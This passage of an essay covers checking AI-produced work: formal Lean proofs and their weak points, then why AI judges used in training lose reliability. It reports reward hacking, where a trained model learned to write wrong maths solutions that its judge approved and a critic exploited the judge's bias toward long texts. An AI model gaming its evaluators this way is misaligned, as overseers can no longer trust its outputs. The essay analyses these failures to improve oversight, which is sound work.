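- **The statement.** Lean confirms that a proof establishes the theorem as written, even if that isn't the theorem anyone wanted. Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that its one-line statement matched the version in Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics for Lean.
- **The definitions.** Fermat's theorem needs little beyond whole numbers and powers. The classification of finite simple groups, which Axiom Math's agents proved in October 2026, needs much more. van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, showed what its statement involves in Lean, including definitions of the 26 "sporadic" groups, which belong to none of the regular families. If one definition were so loose that every group satisfied it, the theorem would be easy to prove and worthless.
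- **The axioms.** These are statements that Lean accepts without proof. To write down the classification years before anyone had a formal proof, van Doorn added an axiom that lets Lean accept any claim at all. This was a sensible shortcut for that purpose, but a finished proof that contained it would prove nothing. Anthropic reports that its proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.
- **The checker.** In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), described a bug that made Lean display a bogus, very short proof of the theorem as checked. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Running important proofs through a second checker, written by different people, would guard against such bugs.

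This is very little human work for 13 million lines. The classification requires more, since mathematicians have to read its definitions carefully, but these are still tiny compared with the human proof. The method extends to software when someone can state exactly what a program must do. It can't show that those requirements are the right ones, and on the 737 MAX the software was based on assumptions about sensors and pilots that proved dangerous. For work with no formal statement to prove, people must still judge how the parts fit together.

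### Where the comparison with human review breaks down

Authors in human institutions sometimes hide weaknesses from their reviewers, but each author gets only a few attempts. Training gives an AI model a huge number of attempts with the same judge and reinforces whatever the judge approves, so the model can learn to hide weaknesses without intending to deceive.

Suppose the judge catches 90 percent of one kind of error and 10 percent of another, and a model makes both kinds equally often. The judge then catches 50 percent of errors overall. If the model learns to make each kind in proportion to how often it got past the judge, nine in ten of its errors will be the kind the judge usually misses, and the judge will catch only 18 percent. After another round, it will catch 11 percent. A detection rate that researchers measured with planted errors before training could therefore be far too high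 afterwards, even though the judge has not changed.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of decline in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems, rewarding it when a smaller, fixed model judged its answers correct. The judge's approval rose while the share of correct answers fell, because the trained model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

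The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer when the researchers added a critic. They trained the same model to criticise solutions as well as write them, and rewarded the critic when the judge rejected a solution. The best accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded the model for answers that were actually correct. But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but also stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors in full.

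Human reviewers are also more varied than AI judges. The AI reviewers in the planted-error tests complemented one another to some extent, but judges who only give verdicts seem to share most of their mistakes. If k judges make errors with a correlation of r, the average of their votes is about as reliable as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of Qwen3 models on one benchmark, and 0.66 to 0.71 within juries of MiniMax models. With a correlation of 0.95, nine judges are worth 1.05 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.7 they are worth 1.4.

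Mixing models from different companies also left their errors correlated. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models was right 89.61 percent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model. An organisation that wants judges with different blind spots may do better to add a human or a program that runs the code than another language model.

Repeated AI review is cheaper than a human panel, but averaging the verdicts removes only the random part of a judge's errors. A model trained against that judge can still exploit errors the judge makes consistently. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight separate verdicts from their judge on every answer, and without a critic the model still learned to fool the judge.

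The low cost of AI reviewers is more useful for measuring how well they work. A company can plant errors in thousands of documents and estimate how often an AI reviewer catches each kind. No journal could afford to test human referees on that scale. The company would have to repeat the test as training went on, using errors from the model's latest work. It would also have to have people, or a judge that took no part in the training, check a sample of the answers that the reviewer had approved.
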